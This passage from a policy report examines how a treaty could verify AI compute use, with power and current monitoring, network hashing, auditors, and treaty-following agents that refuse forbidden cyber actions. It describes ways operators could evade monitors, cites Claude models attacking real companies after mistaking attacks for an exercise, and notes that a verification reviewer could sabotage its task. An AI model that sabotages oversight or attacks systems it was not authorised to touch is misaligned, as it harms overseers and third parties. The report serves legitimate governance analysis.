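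Power measurements give a better idea of whether chips are training a model or running one (inference). In a large training run, the chips alternate in step between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference handles many requests at different times, so its power use has no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and found that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five minutes.

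An operator who varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. These results are encouraging but come from simulated power data. The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so it flags other work with a similar rhythm.

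A sensor on each chip can detect undeclared work more quickly. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during its declared work, idling and inference. Software then flagged any activity that didn't match the recording. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This approach suits an exempt monitor because its declared work should be fairly steady inference.

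But an operator can hide later training from the system by secretly training a model while inspectors make the reference recording. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings completely hid one kind of later training. The system also raised no alarms on the declared work, so the inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Network taps record traffic instead of power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. The operator keeps the data and inspectors keep the hashes. They can later pick a hash and have the operator send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in a thousand is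 false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The device would also rewrite parts of messages where an operator could hide information.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months. The device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but would not directly prevent the work. They leave open how inspectors would decide whether declared work is allowed.

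Inspectors could also require slow links between chips, which allow inference but hinder large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. However, each group could still be used to train a model on its own.

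The operator declares which model the cluster ran and on which inputs. To check this in detail, inspectors can rerun a random sample of the work at a second data centre and compare the outputs. They can then add up the declared work and see whether it accounts for all the computation that the power readings imply. The same model can give slightly different outputs on the same input, so it is hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from a false declaration. A bigger problem is that both governments must trust the second data centre with the model's weights. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only three include rerunning, while seven include on-site inspectors.

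Security features in the chips could log what each chip ran. Baker and colleagues think this would eventually give the clearest view of a chip's activity, but governments would have to trust the chip's suppliers and may have to replace insecure chips. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years. In 2026 Scher still said that verifying how chips are used needs significant research.

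Secure chips could also block any model that is not on an approved list. The treaty could list a hash of an exempt tool's exact weights, so that chips would reject a retrained version. Scher points out that the closest precedent, copy protection for digital media and software, has a poor record. Approving a model is also difficult, because tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

Human inspectors may notice things that instruments miss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests similarly putting full-time auditors in AI organisations. Good auditors may be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

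Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But both methods work less well when few people know a secret and those people are loyal, so they are likely to work poorly for a defensive model run by a small intelligence unit.

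### Diverting 1,000 chips

Suppose a government declares a cluster of 1,000 H100s for running a monitor, then secretly uses it to train a new model. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and runs at 50 per cent utilisation, which gives about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. The 16 chips that their draft allows outside monitored sites would take 7.3 days to reach its approval threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach its ban at $10^{24}$. The cluster is 62.5 times as fast, so it would reach the approval threshold in about three hours and the ban in about 12 days.

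| Check | When it would reveal the diversion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Probably never | The site uses only about a megawatt and looks the same from above |
| Chip register, updated every 90 days | Never | All the chips are where the owner declared them |
| Current probe on every chip | Within seconds | Tested on one chip running a small model |
| Power meter on the cluster's supply | Within minutes, or probably a day if the owner disguises the training | Tested only in simulation |
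| Slow links between groups of 128 chips | It would not, but one group alone would need three months | Groups may be able to train together over slow links |
| Rerunning a daily sample of declared work | Within a day or two | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tap on links to the outside | When someone sends the results out | The owner can use the new model inside |
| Logs kept by secure chips | Almost at once | Not ready |
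| Resident auditors | Perhaps within days | They have to see the right records |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Probably after weeks or months | Somebody has to know and talk |

Power measurement looks like the best chance of a warning within 12 days, but it has to be done at the right scale. If each of 1,000 probes raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 114 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a real diversion would set off hundreds of probes at once. A single meter would produce far fewer alarms, and disguising the run from it would lengthen training. With the overhead that Kimpson and colleagues found in small experiments, the government would need 23 to 43 days to train an equally good model.

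A government willing to wait longer could divert 100 chips and leave the other 900 monitoring. It would then need 117 days, which gives auditors and informants more time. But the meter would have to detect the rhythm of a job using roughly a tenth of the cluster's power, whereas the main job in the simulation used 90 per cent of peak power. Both versions of this diversion are smaller than the cases for which Baker and colleagues designed their six layers, which involve thousands of chips running for months.

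An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, and the draft by Scher and colleagues requires chips to stay off when inspectors cannot get enough assurance about their use. But the United States and China have vetoes, and both must also agree before the council can approve a challenge inspection, so under the draft's wording either could apparently delay an investigation of its own cluster.

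Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. That seems sensible for a 12-day diversion if false alarms are rare enough for governments to tolerate the inspections.

These checks would give little warning of a smaller change to the model. Retraining a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens, which may be enough to remove its refusals, takes about $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. That is six seconds of the cluster's capacity, or just over six minutes on 16 chips that the owner does not have to declare.

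### Finding flaws to fix or to exploit

Even if technical checks show that the cluster is running the approved model, that nobody has retrained it, and that it is doing only inference, inspectors still would not know whether the owner is using the flaws the model finds to repair software or to prepare an attack. The power readings would look the same in both cases, and rerunning the work would only confirm that the model found the flaws.

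Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI system is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. They mostly avoid the second problem in their draft by assuming that existing models are fairly weak, but it would arise under an agreement that exempted a powerful cyber-defence model.

The model's target is often better evidence of its purpose than its technique is. A government has a good reason to test its own power grid and usually no innocent reason to break into a neighbour's. But both grids may use the same router, and a flaw that the model finds in the router at home can be exploited abroad until someone patches it. The model's owner may also keep the flaw secret. The US government, for example, has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or withhold it for intelligence work.

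A treaty could require owners to log every flaw their model finds and report it to the software's maker within, say, 90 days. Inspectors could check the log against hashes of the model's output once a patch was available, when the information would be less dangerous. This would make it harder to stockpile flaws secretly, but would not stop an owner from exploiting a flaw before it was patched. Software makers are often slow to write patches, so inspectors might have to wait a long time.

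Monitors raise a similar difficulty. A model that searches satellite images for hidden data centres produces a list that its owner could give to inspectors or to bomber crews. If the owner shared the findings with all parties, they could confirm that the monitor was doing its declared job, but the owner could still use the findings for other purposes.

Inspectors could learn more by reading what people ask the model to do. Scher suggests running classifiers on every prompt, answer and tool call to detect forbidden research, and inspectors could use the same method to detect cyberattacks. Many companies already screen their models' conversations. Scher expects it to be easy to add a new forbidden category but very hard to prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything. Users can disguise a request, and because inference needs relatively few chips, an owner could run a copy of the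 model at an unscreened site.

Reading everything would also expose a lot of private information. A cluster that serves the public handles people's medical questions and companies' plans, and one that defends a power grid handles a list of the grid's weak points. A classifier could keep most of this from inspectors by showing them only the requests it flags. But if it screens a million requests a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, inspectors will see 1,000 innocent requests daily, and some may describe flaws that haven't been fixed.

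The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, which is probably necessary for military and intelligence agencies to accept an agreement. But those agencies are also likely to run many of the exempt monitors and defences, so inspectors would have the least access where a system's purpose is hardest to check. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for political repression.

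Inspectors may find better evidence of a model's purpose in the software that surrounds it than in its weights. That software might contain a list of networks the model may access and instructions to send each flaw it finds to a repair team. Scher ranks AI-assisted code review first among the verification mechanisms for declared organisations. An AI reviewer would read the code, experiment logs and research documents, then report only what bears on compliance, so that human inspectors never see the rest.

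Programmers already use AI reviewers to find bugs, but ordinary code isn't written to fool them. According to Scher, an AI reviewer used to verify a treaty would have to resist manipulation, be good enough at the task and not sabotage the verification. Inspectors would also have to confirm that it had reviewed all the right code every time. A weak reviewer would probably miss deliberately hidden flaws, as weak monitors did in the oversight games described earlier, and a strong one might itself need an exemption from the treaty's limits.

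Even a perfect review covers only the code the reviewer sees. Afterwards, an owner could change the list of permitted networks in a few seconds, so inspectors would need hashes of the running program as well as of the weights. They could check these hashes routinely at a declared site, but not at a site they had not found.

### Agents built to obey a treaty

Another approach is to make the AI system refuse forbidden work. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that generally follow their government's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. If a treaty banned attacks on power grids, such an agent would look for flaws in its own country's grid when asked, but would refuse an order to shut down a neighbour's grid.

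The main attraction of AI agents that refuse to break the treaty is that they could make monitoring less intrusive. If other governments could verify that a government's agents would refuse, they might not have to read every instruction it gave them. The agents would also apply the rules while they worked, whereas inspectors often discover a violation afterwards.

The agents would have to interpret the treaty, and lawyers often disagree about what treaties mean. The article considers two solutions: agents could apply the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. It also argues that a state should be legally responsible for what its agents do. It leaves aside agents that private companies deploy. This is a large omission for cyber defence, since companies run many of the networks that need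 defending.

Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI agent will obey a treaty. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably build systems with treaty-abiding principles from the AI of 2024, with a few years of substantial effort. They thought it might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems, much like the general problem of alignment. An owner with the weights could also retrain the agent to ignore the treaty, so other governments would still need to check which version was running.

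A government could also leave the agent unchanged and lie to it, for example by saying that a neighbour's power grid is the government's own or that the operation is an exercise. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Claude models attacked real companies after mistaking the attacks for part of an exercise or simulation. An agent trying to follow the treaty could make the same mistake.

Requiring proof of permission to enter a network would help. Each network's owner could sign permissions with a cryptographic key registered with an international body, and agents would refuse to enter a network without a valid permission. Inspectors could check the signatures without learning what flaws an agent had found, and a government could no longer pass off a neighbour's grid as its own. But an agent would not need outside permission to study a router in the government's own lab, even if the neighbour's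 grid uses the same model.
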